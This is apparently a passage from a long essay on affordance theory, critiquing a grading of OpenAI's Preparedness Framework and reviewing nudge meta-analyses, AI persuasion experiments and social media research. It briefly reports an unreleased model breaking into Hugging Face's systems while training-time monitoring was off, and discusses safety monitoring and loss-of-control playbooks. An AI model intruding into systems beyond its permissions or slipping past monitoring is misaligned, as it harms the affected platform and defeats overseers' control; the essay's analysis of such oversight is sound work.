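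The last part refers to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. The clause makes one company's precautions depend on another's conduct, which formal models of competition examine. But OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only if it judges that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully rise, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Coggins and colleagues quote these conditions in an endnote but leave them out of the finding. The first condition is weakened because OpenAI itself judges the overall risk, although outsiders could at least check whether it had announced a change.

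### An outdated claim and a policy under revision

Coggins and colleagues also argue that the board's committee cannot hold the chief executive to account, partly because he "co-leads" it. They cite OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's founding, which named Sam Altman among its leaders. But OpenAI changed the committee in September of that year. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) describes it as an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and does not list Altman as a member. Fortune (2024) reported that he was leaving it. The claim that he co-leads the committee was therefore about a year out of date when the paper appeared.

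The committee has since gained authority. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware had made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements to allow OpenAI's new business structure. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which states that it governs safety practices across the company.

The error weakens the argument about independence but not the rest of the finding. The chief executive still appoints the advisory group and makes the final decisions, which the board "may" reverse under the policy. According to the 2024 update, the committee and the full board can delay a release, but the graded document does not state this power explicitly. Coggins and colleagues also mention that the board tried and failed to hold the chief executive to account in 2023. They graded the clauses without assessing perception, dexterity and legitimacy for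 each actor, and the committee's history suggests that legitimacy matters a great deal here.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to still be in force, although the company is replacing it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach and published a separate document for its legal duties. In August Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a coming model called Astra might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating and linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's announcement of version 2. In November CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical'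 cybersecurity rating* described a release rated on the same scale, and no version 3 seems to have appeared by the middle of that month.

These events offer a partial check on the grades. Version 2 calls for OpenAI to halt development of a model at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra after finding that it might meet the threshold. The policy had also said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, which evidently did not happen. A text that only requests a halt may therefore have helped produce one. But the breach and the public attention it drew could have led to a pause without any policy, so the episode cannot show how much effect the clause had.

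### Would two graders agree?

A reader of Davis's 2015 post asked whether any objective standard exists for choosing a grade. Coggins and colleagues do not report having two people grade the clauses independently, which is the usual check in this kind of research. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

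Suppose two people grade the same 20 clauses of a policy. Anna finds 14 requests, 6 clauses that allow something and no demands. Ben finds 9 requests, 5 clauses that allow something and 6 demands. They agree on 13 clauses, or 65%. With these totals they would agree on about 39% by chance, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. In 6 of their 7 disagreements, Anna saw a request where Ben saw a demand, so only Anna could report that the policy contains no demands.

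Graders could easily disagree about OpenAI's policy. It says that models with high capability "must have" sufficient safeguards before release, and that every covered model undergoes automated evaluations first. Someone grading the wording would call these demands, while someone asking what would stop the company from ignoring them would call them requests. Coggins and colleagues take the second approach, and they leave the instruction to halt development out of their tables of graded clauses.

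The definition of a demand has also changed. Davis wrote in 2015 that people can rebuff even demands, for example by modifying an iPhone to accept software from outside Apple's App Store. Coggins and colleagues hold that nobody can work around a demand. Under the 2015 definition, a clause that OpenAI could break with some difficulty might still count as a demand.

Graders would probably agree more often if they fixed the list of clauses in advance and recorded wording and enforcement separately. Kozlowska describes a similar aid for software, the walkthrough method, in which reviewers go through an app in stages, from signing up to leaving. The method would at least ensure that they grade the same features.

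The general conclusion about OpenAI's policy depends less on the grades, since *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post that does not use affordance theory, also concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards do not specify the level of assurance required. The grading adds a record of who can do what. For instance, the clause on filibustering allows the chief executive to proceed and refuses the advisory group a veto.

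### Whether a document can refuse

Coggins and colleagues argue that the policy cannot demand anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". Yet they grade the clause on filibustering as a refusal. They define a refusal, like a demand, as something nobody can work around, so a PDF file that is too weak to demand an evaluation is also too weak to refuse a veto. The advisory group lacks a veto because the chief executive runs the company, and deleting the file would not change that.

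The argument from material is also too broad, because it applies to every contract and statute. The ban on buses on Robert Moses's parkways was only a rule, but a rule can be as hard to ignore as a wall when police and courts enforce it. Coggins and colleagues cite earlier studies that treat policies, metaphors and curricula as affording actions. Such studies are reasonable if they grade the enforcement along with the text. If they leave out enforcement, the concept of affordance begins to cover anything that influences anyone, which is a common complaint about affordance theory.

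Software can turn a written rule into a demand in the strict sense. According to Constantin, OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for its most capable models. Monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated its abilities. If the training program would not start without the monitor, nobody would have to judge whether a model was dangerous enough to need monitoring. Someone with the right password could still change the program, so a grader would have to ask who has the password.

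## Literature reviews: is the concept too vague?

Writers have applied the concept of affordances to stairs, telephones, loan software and the clauses of a company's safety policy. A concept this broad may explain little about any of them. Several researchers have investigated this by collecting publications that use the word and comparing what the writers meant by it.

### What the reviews found

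McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, reviewed how the term is used in human-computer interaction. They searched two bibliographic databases for the word and concentrated on papers from CHI, an annual conference they considered representative of the field. Of the nineteen papers they reviewed, eight followed Gibson, for whom an affordance is a possible action whether or not anyone notices it. Six followed Norman's 1988 book and used the word to mean a perceived suggestion about how to use something. The other five followed neither. One called an on-screen joystick an affordance, and another described a butterfly's movement as affording chasing.

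McGrenere and Ho concluded that the concept had "marginal value because it lacks specific meaning". That seems slightly harsh, since fourteen of the nineteen papers used one of two recognisable definitions. But an object can have an affordance under one definition and lack it under the other. A door with neither a handle nor a push plate affords opening in Gibson's sense to anyone able to push it, but not in Norman's original sense, because nothing on the door suggests how to open it. Researchers using different definitions could therefore correctly count different numbers of affordances in the same building.

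A paper's references don't show which sense of "affordance" it uses. McGrenere and Ho found that most authors who cited Gibson still used the word as Norman did. In *Understanding and using technological affordances* (2004), a reply to critics of their work on education, Conole and Dyke traced their usage to both Gibson and Norman, which leaves it unclear which sense they meant.

Others in education have been more hostile to the term. Wright and Parchoma (2011), in *Technologies for learning?*, draw on a 2005 article in which Oliver argued that trying to understand every action an object might make possible leads to an impasse, so that measuring its affordances "becomes speculative rather than analytic". He thought Norman's version had the same fault, concluded that the concept was redundant, and recommended studying how people talk about technology instead. His argument is a good one against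 trying to list every affordance of an object, but it doesn't apply to Warren, who measured one action for people whose leg length he knew.

Wright and Parchoma's own review covered mobile learning, or education with phones and other portable devices. They searched a citation database, narrowed 720 articles to 304 on education, and singled out the ten most cited and the ten most recent. They call the word "affordances" prevalent but name only one paper in each group of ten that uses it, so most of their examples come from less systematic reading. Those examples are still confusing when read together. One article used the word for technical features such as built-in cameras. Another said the primary affordance of mobile learning was that people could carry small devices anywhere. Other studies of mobile devices discussed the affordances of desktop computers.

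Many of the articles also claimed that mobile devices let students learn "anytime, anywhere". Wright and Parchoma tested this by trying to read journal articles from their university library on their own phones. Sometimes they could, but on other attempts the network dropped, the login failed, the battery died or sunlight made the screen unreadable. They present this as a case against talk of affordances, but it better supports talking about them carefully. Once they had specified who was to do what, and where, they could check the claim, and it held only some of the time.

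Social media researchers have met the same problem. Ronzhyn, Cardenal and Batlle (2022), in *Defining affordances in social media research*, systematically reviewed the areas, methods, typologies and definitions in that literature. They found the term blurred and its use inconsistent, and they proposed a single definition. *Reconsidering a multivalent concept* (2023) makes a similar criticism, adds that communication researchers neglect the relation between technology and user, and offers its own framework. Reviewers have been proposing clearer definitions for more than twenty years, but later reviews still find the same confusion.

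This evidence concerns how researchers use the word "affordance", not whether their findings are correct. A paper that calls a joystick an affordance may still have measured correctly how well people steer with it. Inconsistent use of the word does harm when someone tries to combine studies that measured different things under the same name.

### Feature, affordance or outcome

In *Explicating Affordances*, Evans, Pearce and colleagues (2017) analysed 82 scholarly works on communication. Much of this research described an affordance without engaging with other work on the same one, and several studies listed affordances without developing any of them. They proposed that something counts as an affordance only if it is neither a feature of the technology nor an outcome of using it, and if it varies in degree.

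People often write sentences like these about AI:

- "Web search is a key affordance of the new chatbot."
- "Generative AI affords the displacement of translators."
- "Chatbots afford translating a contract."

The sentence about web search fails because search is a feature. "The chatbot lets a journalist check a date without leaving her draft" would pass.

The sentence about displacement describes an outcome. Translators lose work only if clients accept machine translations and agencies respond by employing fewer people. The sentence omits these two steps, the action and aggregation links, and so presents a long social process as a property of the software.

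The sentence about contracts passes the test. Translating is something a person does with a chatbot, and it varies in degree, since a standard lease in Spanish is easier to translate than a patent licence in a language with little training text. But the sentence doesn't specify who is translating. A bilingual lawyer can check the result and sign it, while a tenant who reads only one of the languages can't tell whether clause 9 of the fluent translation is correct. The test should also require the sentence to specify the actor.

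The condition about degree departs from Gibson, whom McGrenere and Ho read as implying that an affordance either exists or doesn't. They proposed two scales, one for how easy the action is and one for how clearly the available information indicates it. Both depend on the user. For example, adding a menu can help novices but slow expert computer users, who may prefer to type a short command from memory.

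### Three further meanings around AI

AI researchers have brought in senses of their own, starting with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. The standard model there consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities that an action in one state leads to another. Algorithms usually assume that every action is available in every state. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, use affordances to narrow the choice. They give each action an "intent", the result it should bring about, and define an affordance as the set of state-action pairs that achieve the intent closely enough. A pair of state *s* and action *a* qualifies if

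d(I_a(s), P(·|s, a)) ≤ ε

Here I_a(s) is the intended distribution over next states, P(·|s, a) is the actual one, d is the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is the tolerance.

Suppose the intent of a robot's action "make coffee" is to end with a full cup every time. In the kitchen, the coffee machine fails once in twenty attempts, so the distance between the intended and actual outcomes is 0.05. The pair "in the kitchen, make coffee" is in the affordance if the tolerance is 0.1 but not if it is 0.01. The garage has no machine, so the distance there is 1 and the pair "in the garage, make coffee" is excluded at any tolerance below 1.

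A smaller set of actions makes planning faster but may omit useful ones. Khetarpal and colleagues made the tolerance stricter in a simulated grid where moves sometimes failed, and the agent's plans generally lost value as it had fewer actions to choose from.

Khetarpal and colleagues point out that a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent with an upset stomach, who would get a negative reward from drinking it. Their definition therefore separates affordances from incentives.

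Liao and Holz (2025), in *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality*, partly rejoin the two. Computational rationality models people as choosing the best action they can with limited information, time and mental effort. On this theory, people infer affordances from an internal model of the world and cannot perceive them directly, contrary to Gibson's claim. An "external affordance" is a physically feasible action. An "internal affordance" is a person's inference about that action, which contains her confidence that she can do it and the utility she predicts from doing it. For example, someone may be confident that she can tap a stranger on the head but not do it because she expects it to go badly.

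An upset stomach changes the internal affordance of making coffee but not the external one. The theory at least offers an answer to the problem of affordance selection, which Starzak and Schlicht call unsolved. Liao and Holz support the theory with thought experiments, which don't show whether people actually choose this way.

AI safety researchers generally use "affordances" in another sense, in which the actor is the software. In Apollo Research's playbook on loss of control, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) define affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world available to an AI system". The playbook distinguishes these system affordances from permissions, which are authorisations to use them. For example, an assistant's access to an email account is a system affordance, while a rule that it may send only approved messages limits its permissions.

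| Sense | Who acts | What an affordance is | Does it include what the action pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson | An animal or person | A possible action | No |
| Norman in 1988 | A user | A perceived suggestion about use | No |
| Khetarpal and colleagues | A software agent | State-action pairs that achieve an intent | No |
| Liao and Holz, internal affordance | A person | An inferred action with confidence and predicted utility | Yes |
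| Stix and colleagues | An AI system | A resource or opportunity to affect the world | No |

### How mixed meanings mislead

Consider an insurer that wants a program to summarise claims. A safety reviewer reports, correctly, that the program can read one file at a time and put text on a screen. It can't send email, make payments or alter records. A manager then argues:

1. The claims program has few affordances.
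2. Tools with few affordances change little about how people work.
3. The claims program will therefore change little about how people work.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the reviewer meant what the program can do and the second premise is about what its users can do. With the summaries, a claims adjuster settles a routine claim in 12 minutes instead of 30, so she can settle 40 in an eight-hour day instead of 16. If customers prefer insurers that pay quickly, the program could put pressure on every other insurer in the market, even though the program itself has very limited access.

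The mistake also works in reverse. A program may have access to payments and every shared folder without letting its users do anything new. Safety reviewers would then find much to worry about, while researchers studying office work would find nothing new.

Liao and Holz's concept of internal affordances can lead to a different error. Because internal affordances include predicted utility, someone who says that new software affords a bank the dismissal of its loan officers might conclude from the definition, without any evidence about the bank, that the bank expects to gain by dismissing them.

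### In defence of a loose word

A word that several disciplines share can be useful even when they disagree about its meaning, because it gives researchers in one field a reason to read work in another. Khetarpal and colleagues, for example, took inspiration from Gibson's and Chemero's work on animals and developed a method for planning algorithms. *Researching affordances* gives some support to this view, holding that scholars continually renegotiate the concept but that its core, the possibilities for action that an environment or artefact offers a living being, remains stable.

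System affordances fall outside even that core, since an AI system is not a living being. Oliver, as quoted by Wright and Parchoma, answers that inconsistent terms give a false impression of coherence and hide problems. The history of the term's use in reinforcement learning is compatible with both positions. The loose word helped the idea spread between fields, but Khetarpal and colleagues had to define it exactly before they could prove or test anything.

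Many information systems researchers, who study how organisations use computers, have tried to make the concept of affordances more explanatory by combining it with critical realism. This is Roy Bhaskar's view that observable events arise from underlying structures with causal powers. Volkoff and Strong combined the two in 2013 to explain how organisations change with new technology. Critics within the field object that Gibson was not a critical realist, that the two theories have little in common, and that other researchers use affordances successfully without critical realism.

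One proposal is to turn instead to the new mechanical philosophy, which examines how scientists explain by describing mechanisms. In its "methodological" version, researchers look for the pathway from cause to effect without committing to a theory of what causes ultimately are. This suits questions about structural risk, but it is so far more a suggestion than a method. An affordance would cover only the start of such a pathway, the situation link.

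### How strict the definition needs to be

*What is an affordance*, a paper on computers in teaching, identifies three main points of disagreement about the word: direct perception, invariant properties and complementarity, the fit between an object and a particular actor. An explanation of how AI changes incentives doesn't need to settle whether people perceive affordances directly. It matters whether adjusters find out that the program speeds up their work, but not whether they see this for themselves or hear it from a colleague. The affordance doesn't have to be invariant either, as long as the researcher records when it changes. Complementarity is essential, because the same program offers different things to an adjuster, a customer and a rival insurer.

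A usable claim about an affordance includes the actor, the action, the setting, and how easily or reliably the actor can perform the action. "An adjuster at this insurer can settle a routine claim in 12 minutes with the program" meets this standard, and anyone with access to the office could test it by timing adjusters.

The claim should also leave out what the actor gains. Suppose one insurer buys the program to save staff time, and another buys it a year later because customers are leaving for faster rivals. Adjusters at both firms can do the same things with it. If a researcher counted the gain as part of the affordance, she would wrongly conclude that the program, rather than the market, had changed.

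## Controlled experiments on nudges and personalised steering

A firm can change what its staff do without giving them new abilities or paying them differently, for example by moving fruit to the front of the canteen counter or switching on a software setting that used to be off. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised this idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Choice architecture is the arrangement of options, defaults and information within which someone chooses. A nudge is a change to that arrangement that predictably alters behaviour while keeping every option open and economic incentives roughly the same.

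Researchers have tested nudges in hundreds of controlled experiments. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants. These experiments provide more information about the action link than any other kind of evidence about design, so researchers have argued fiercely over their combined results.

### How a default works

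A default is the option that takes effect if someone does nothing. Suppose a firm installs an AI assistant that can answer routine emails and turns it on for everyone. Dana, who manages orders, leaves it on. Researchers usually give three reasons why people stay with a default.

Changing the default takes effort. The switch is three menus down, and to decide sensibly Dana would have to find out which messages the assistant handles badly. She may also treat the setting as advice, assuming the IT department chose "on" because it trusts the assistant. The third reason, which takes longer to matter, is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. After a month Dana is used to getting thirty fewer emails a day, so switching the assistant off would feel like a loss. A colleague whose setting was "off" from the start would see thirty fewer emails a day as a modest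 gain.

An experimenter could separate these reasons for keeping a default. If people abandon the default once the switch is on the first screen, they had kept it because changing it took effort. If they abandon it on learning that IT picked the setting at random, they had taken it as advice. If people choose differently when they have to decide on their first day, before they are used to either arrangement, loss aversion becomes a likely explanation.

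The best-known figures on defaults concern organ donation. Mertens and colleagues cite Johnson and Goldstein's comparison of European countries, in which registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law registers people as donors unless they object than where they have to sign up. But the higher figure includes everyone who never thought about the matter. The gap therefore measures how seldom people change a default and doesn't show that the default persuaded anyone to become a donor.

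### Where nudges and affordances meet

The default changed which outcome Dana would get by doing nothing, but not what she could do, since she could turn the assistant on or off under either setting. A nudge also needs someone to arrange the options, whereas a cliff's affordance of falling doesn't depend on anyone arranging it.

Nudges and changes in affordances coincide when a new arrangement makes an action easier or more noticeable. *Effectiveness of workplace choice architecture modification for healthy eating* links most nudges to "opportunity", meaning the factors outside a person that make a behaviour possible or prompt it. Affordance theory is mainly about the factors that make a behaviour possible, while nudging is mainly about those that prompt it. Ease seems to matter a good deal. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* describes a review of healthy-eating studies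 in which making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels or attractive graphics.

### From 0.43 to nearly zero

Studies of nudges measure different things, such as calories, savings and kilowatt-hours. To combine them, Mertens and colleagues used Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in units of the spread between people:

d = (average with the nudge − average without it) / standard deviation

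Mertens and colleagues found an average effect size of d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. If behaviour follows a bell curve, 0.43 means that the average nudged person does more of the desired thing than about 67% of people without the nudge, compared with 50% if the nudge had no effect. The effects varied widely, and they estimated that about 15% of nudges would backfire.

Mertens and colleagues also found that small studies reported larger effects than big ones. This can happen because of publication bias, when researchers or journals don't publish small studies that find no effect. On the corrected data, the average would fall to 0.31 if the bias were moderate and to 0.08 if it were severe. Mertens and colleagues thought their data only partly supported the severe case and kept the higher, unadjusted average as their main result.

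Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. They ran several models of publication bias instead of assuming in advance how severe it was, and gave more weight to the models that predicted the data best. The average effect fell to 0.04.

| Kind of nudge | Example | Average d, uncorrected | Average d, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
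| All | | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Information | Telling households how much energy their neighbours use | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure | Setting a default | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assistance | Sending a reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The title of their letter overstates its results. For nudges as a whole, the data fitted "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally well. The evidence against an average effect was strong only for information nudges. For structure nudges, which include defaults, the plausible range for the average effect was 0.00 to 0.43.

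Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They emphasised the variation in effects more than these averages. Even with severe bias, 95% of the effects would lie within 1.00 of the average, so some nudges could work very well and others could do real harm. They named defaults as one of the few kinds of nudge they expected to work consistently.

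An average this mixed may not mean much. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1* on their blog Data Colada, looked up the largest and smallest effects for reminders and for food. The largest reminder effect came from a trial with 46 adolescents, in which one group received texts about their bedtimes and the other did not. The texts made no difference overall, but the meta-analysis included only the result for the 20 white participants, who slept longer.

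The largest food effect, a d of 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when it served 50% more pasta. Barbara Rolls, who ran the study, told Simmons and colleagues that it involved no nudging, since customers had no choice of portion. She seems to be right, because a standard plate limited how much pasta customers could eat, so the study changed what they could do rather than steering their choices. The figure is also inflated. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that everyone who cleared the plate got the same score, which reduced the standard deviation and so raised d. Measured by calories in the whole meal, d was about 0.80.

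Simmons and colleagues find the average of zero, after correction for publication bias, just as hard to believe. Defaults plainly change behaviour, so the average could be zero only if other nudges backfired badly enough to cancel them out. Replication Index traces the zero to the models' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive, with most close to zero and a few large. Fitting a symmetrical curve to these estimates implies that nearly half of all nudges backfire and that researchers left those results unpublished. A lopsided curve, with many tiny effects and a few large ones, would fit the published results without assuming any missing failures, and the data aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

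Replication Index then averages only the positive half of the modelled effects and gets 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. Such an average would be positive for any spread-out distribution centred on zero, and a planner who doesn't know in advance which half her nudge falls in can't count on either figure.

### Published trials and government trials

The best way to avoid publication bias is to study a complete set of trials. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) used the records of every trial run by two "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to government services in the United States. They compared these trials with nudge trials published in academic journals. Some of the details below come from their 2020 working paper.

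| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from the nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

Here "take-up" means doing whatever the nudge encouraged, such as getting a vaccination or paying a fine on time.

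Small samples and selective publication together explain most of the gap. The typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points, and an estimate in such a trial has to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, most such trials will find nothing significant, and the few that do will, by luck, overstate the effect at least threefold. If only those few are published, the published average will be overstated to the same degree. DellaVigna and Linos estimated in the working paper that trials without a significant result had about a 10% chance of being published.

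In the published version, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Academics more often dealt with people face to face or redesigned the choice itself, while the units mostly sent letters and emails. Having academics on the team made no difference to the size of the effect.

The estimate of 1.4 percentage points is probably the most trustworthy one available for a government letter. It doesn't cover defaults, which DellaVigna and Linos excluded and which the units had rarely been free to change. An effect of this size is still valuable, because sending a better letter costs almost nothing and 14,000 more people act for every million who receive one.

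### Nudges that adjust themselves

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" for steering that is personalised from data and continually updated as the person responds. Yeung (2016), *‘Hypernudge’*, compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. The hump slows an ambulance as much as a joyrider. Google Maps suggests a route for one driver, and if she ignores it, works out a new one from her position and the traffic. The hump is a doubtful example of a nudge, since drivers slow down to avoid damaging their cars. But the same contrast holds for a letter, which is the same for everyone and doesn't change after it is posted.

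Yeung describes three kinds of updating in personalised steering. The options in front of a person change with her own behaviour, the operator collects data that it can use elsewhere, and trends across the whole population feed back into what each person sees. Scale also matters, because a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, while a change to Facebook's ranking can affect millions of people at once. Yeung reports that the average user had about 1,500 posts available each day and looked at 300, so the ranking largely determined what people saw.

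Karen Yeung calls hypernudging "extraordinarily strong", but she offers no measurement of its effects, and she was writing before the corrections to the nudge literature. An average effect near zero is still compatible with her claim, because effects vary around that average. Suppose a savings app has 1,000 customers, and a weekly reminder leads 500 of them to save £4 more and annoys the other 500 into saving £4 less. An experimenter who sends it to everyone will report an average effect of zero. If the app learns who responds well and reminds only them, savings rise by £2 per customer on average. An operator that can test constantly and drop what fails can therefore do better than the average effect.

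Personalised steering depends on whether data can predict who will respond well, and the meta-analyses of nudges can't show this. Mertens and colleagues found large differences between studies, which don't establish the stable differences between people that personalisation needs.

### Debaters against chatbots

A chatbot can adjust to what someone has just said, so conversation is a natural test of responsive steering. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes. They were randomly assigned to discuss the proposal with an AI or human persuader, or to chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and were not told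 which kind of partner they had.

Some of the human persuaders were highly skilled. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, had chosen the topics, and had done about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm. The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the unrelated chat | AI's lead |
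|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters train against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters improved slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

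Hackenburg and colleagues favour the quantity of information as the explanation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 under the limits. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive. This part of the evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not assign the number of claims directly, and the limits also reduced the length and speed of the AI's replies.

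In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. So the AI's advantage extended to real donations, though small ones.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. The 12.9 points are not comparable with the nudge units' 1.4 points, because the first figure measures stated opinion straight after a paid conversation and the second measures whether people acted on a letter.

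Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people, but their main comparisons did not include a fixed message or an AI with personal data about the person it was talking to. They therefore can't show that conversation persuades better than a leaflet, which could also contain 37 claims, or that personalisation adds anything. The AI was instructed simply to supply information, yet it outperformed people in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants, which suggests that it did not need a separate approach for each group. A proper test of hypernudging would randomly assign people to a fixed message, a conversation, or a conversation with an AI that knows their history, and would keep the number of claims the same in all three.

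### Whether steering is manipulation

Yeung's main objection to nudges is moral. In the tradition she draws on, people decide for themselves when they weigh reasons they accept. Many nudges bypass that process by exploiting mental shortcuts, which treats people as things to manage. She thinks consent doesn't solve the problem because hardly anyone reads the terms, and she cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one meets would take 244 hours a year. She also imagines a canteen that puts up a sign explaining why the healthy food is at the front. The sign would make the arrangement honest but might make it less effective, and she quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that such techniques "work best in the dark".

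The evidence on that last point goes against her. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that nudges work about as well when people know about them as when they don't, but that their effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option. It is hard to call a nudge manipulation if it still works when people know about it and mostly helps them do what they want.

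Defenders of nudging also reply that every design steers people somehow. A canteen has to put something at the front, and an email assistant has to be on or off by default. Yeung accepts that people always choose within some context. Verbeek made a similar point about technology in general when he defended water-saving showerheads.

The reply that some order is unavoidable is correct, but it does not justify every order. One canteen manager may put salad at the front because it is healthy, and another may put crisps there because they earn more. Both steer customers, who can reasonably object only to the second. Nor does the reply excuse Yeung's hardest case, a social network that arranges its news feed to favour certain candidates. Whether an order is acceptable depends on whose purpose it serves, and on whether people can find out and go elsewhere. Legislators who write rules against manipulative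 design have to make the same distinction.

The objection applies less neatly to AI persuasion, because the chatbots gave reasons, which Yeung says nudges avoid. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive. Someone who receives 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can't check many of them. She is deliberating, but the other side alone controls the material. Labelling messages as AI-generated has not so far made them less persuasive, so a label alone probably won't protect her.

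### What a trial of individuals assumes

Nearly all the nudge units' trials assigned individuals at random, as did those of Hackenburg and colleagues. As with the accountants' phones, comparing the two groups is reliable only if there are no spillovers. Researchers usually assume there are none, and often they are right. For example, a letter about one person's parking fine is unlikely to affect whether someone else pays theirs.

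The assumption fails when people compete for something. Suppose 1,000 people want a vaccination and a clinic has 600 places. Half of them get a reminder, and 350 of those book, which leaves 250 places for the other 500. In the trial, reminders appear to raise bookings by 20 points, from 50% to 70%, but the clinic vaccinates 600 people, as it would have without them. DellaVigna and Linos note in the working paper that their comparison did not involve these wider effects, which economists call general-equilibrium effects. Formal models can show when such a trial will mislead.

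Campaigns compete to persuade voters, so if two rivals both buy the best AI, each conversation may still move a voter by several points without changing the overall vote. Neither campaign could safely stop, since its rival's conversations would then go unanswered. Hackenburg and colleagues say that estimating the net effect on society from the effect per conversation would require knowing how often AI persuasion replaces other persuasion, and for whom. They add that where both sides have equal access, influence could pass to the companies that supply the AI, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for.

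## Field studies of social media

Campaigns and newspapers already depend on companies that decide whose messages people see. Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter) rank posts with software that predicts what each user will respond to. Billions of people use these services, and researchers have studied them for about twenty years. These services are the best-studied precedent for how one software design affects the behaviour of a whole society.

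### What posts make possible

Early researchers mostly watched and interviewed users. Around 2010 danah boyd, who had interviewed American teenagers about sites such as MySpace, listed four affordances of social media. Posts last (persistence), anyone can copy them (replicability), they can reach a huge audience (scalability), and strangers can find them (searchability). A joke posted online can therefore reach an employer years later, unlike most jokes told in a school corridor.

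Jeffrey Treem and Paul Leonardi drew up a similar list for workplaces in 2012. It also includes persistence, along with visibility (colleagues can see what someone does and knows), editability (people can revise a message before or after others read it) and association (the tool displays links between people, and between people and documents).

Both lists name properties of posts, so a researcher who wants to test them has to add an actor and an action, as in "a recruiter can find what an applicant wrote at fifteen." Whether recruiters look depends on what they gain from it, which neither list covers.

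In 2015 Peter Nagy and Gina Neff proposed the idea of "imagined affordances". They argued that people act on their beliefs and expectations about what a technology does, even when these are wrong. Someone who thinks Facebook shows her everything her friends post may conclude that a friend has gone quiet, when the software has ranked his posts too low for her to see. In Gaver's terms, seeing all his posts is a false affordance, but her belief in it still affects how she treats him.

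*'Do your own research'* (Tripodi, Garcia and Marwick, 2024) describes people who use online tools to check false claims and end up spreading them. Followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, for instance, used Yandex, a Russian search engine that moderates its results less than others do, to "verify" that the furniture company Wayfair was trafficking children. Other people used Google Scholar's citation counts to make white supremacist journals look respectable. Tripodi and her co-authors call this process "affordance activation", which depends on people taking part in the checking, whatever their intentions. The paper's three cases can show how the process works, but not how many people go through it or how many would have believed the claims anyway.

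### Likes and outrage

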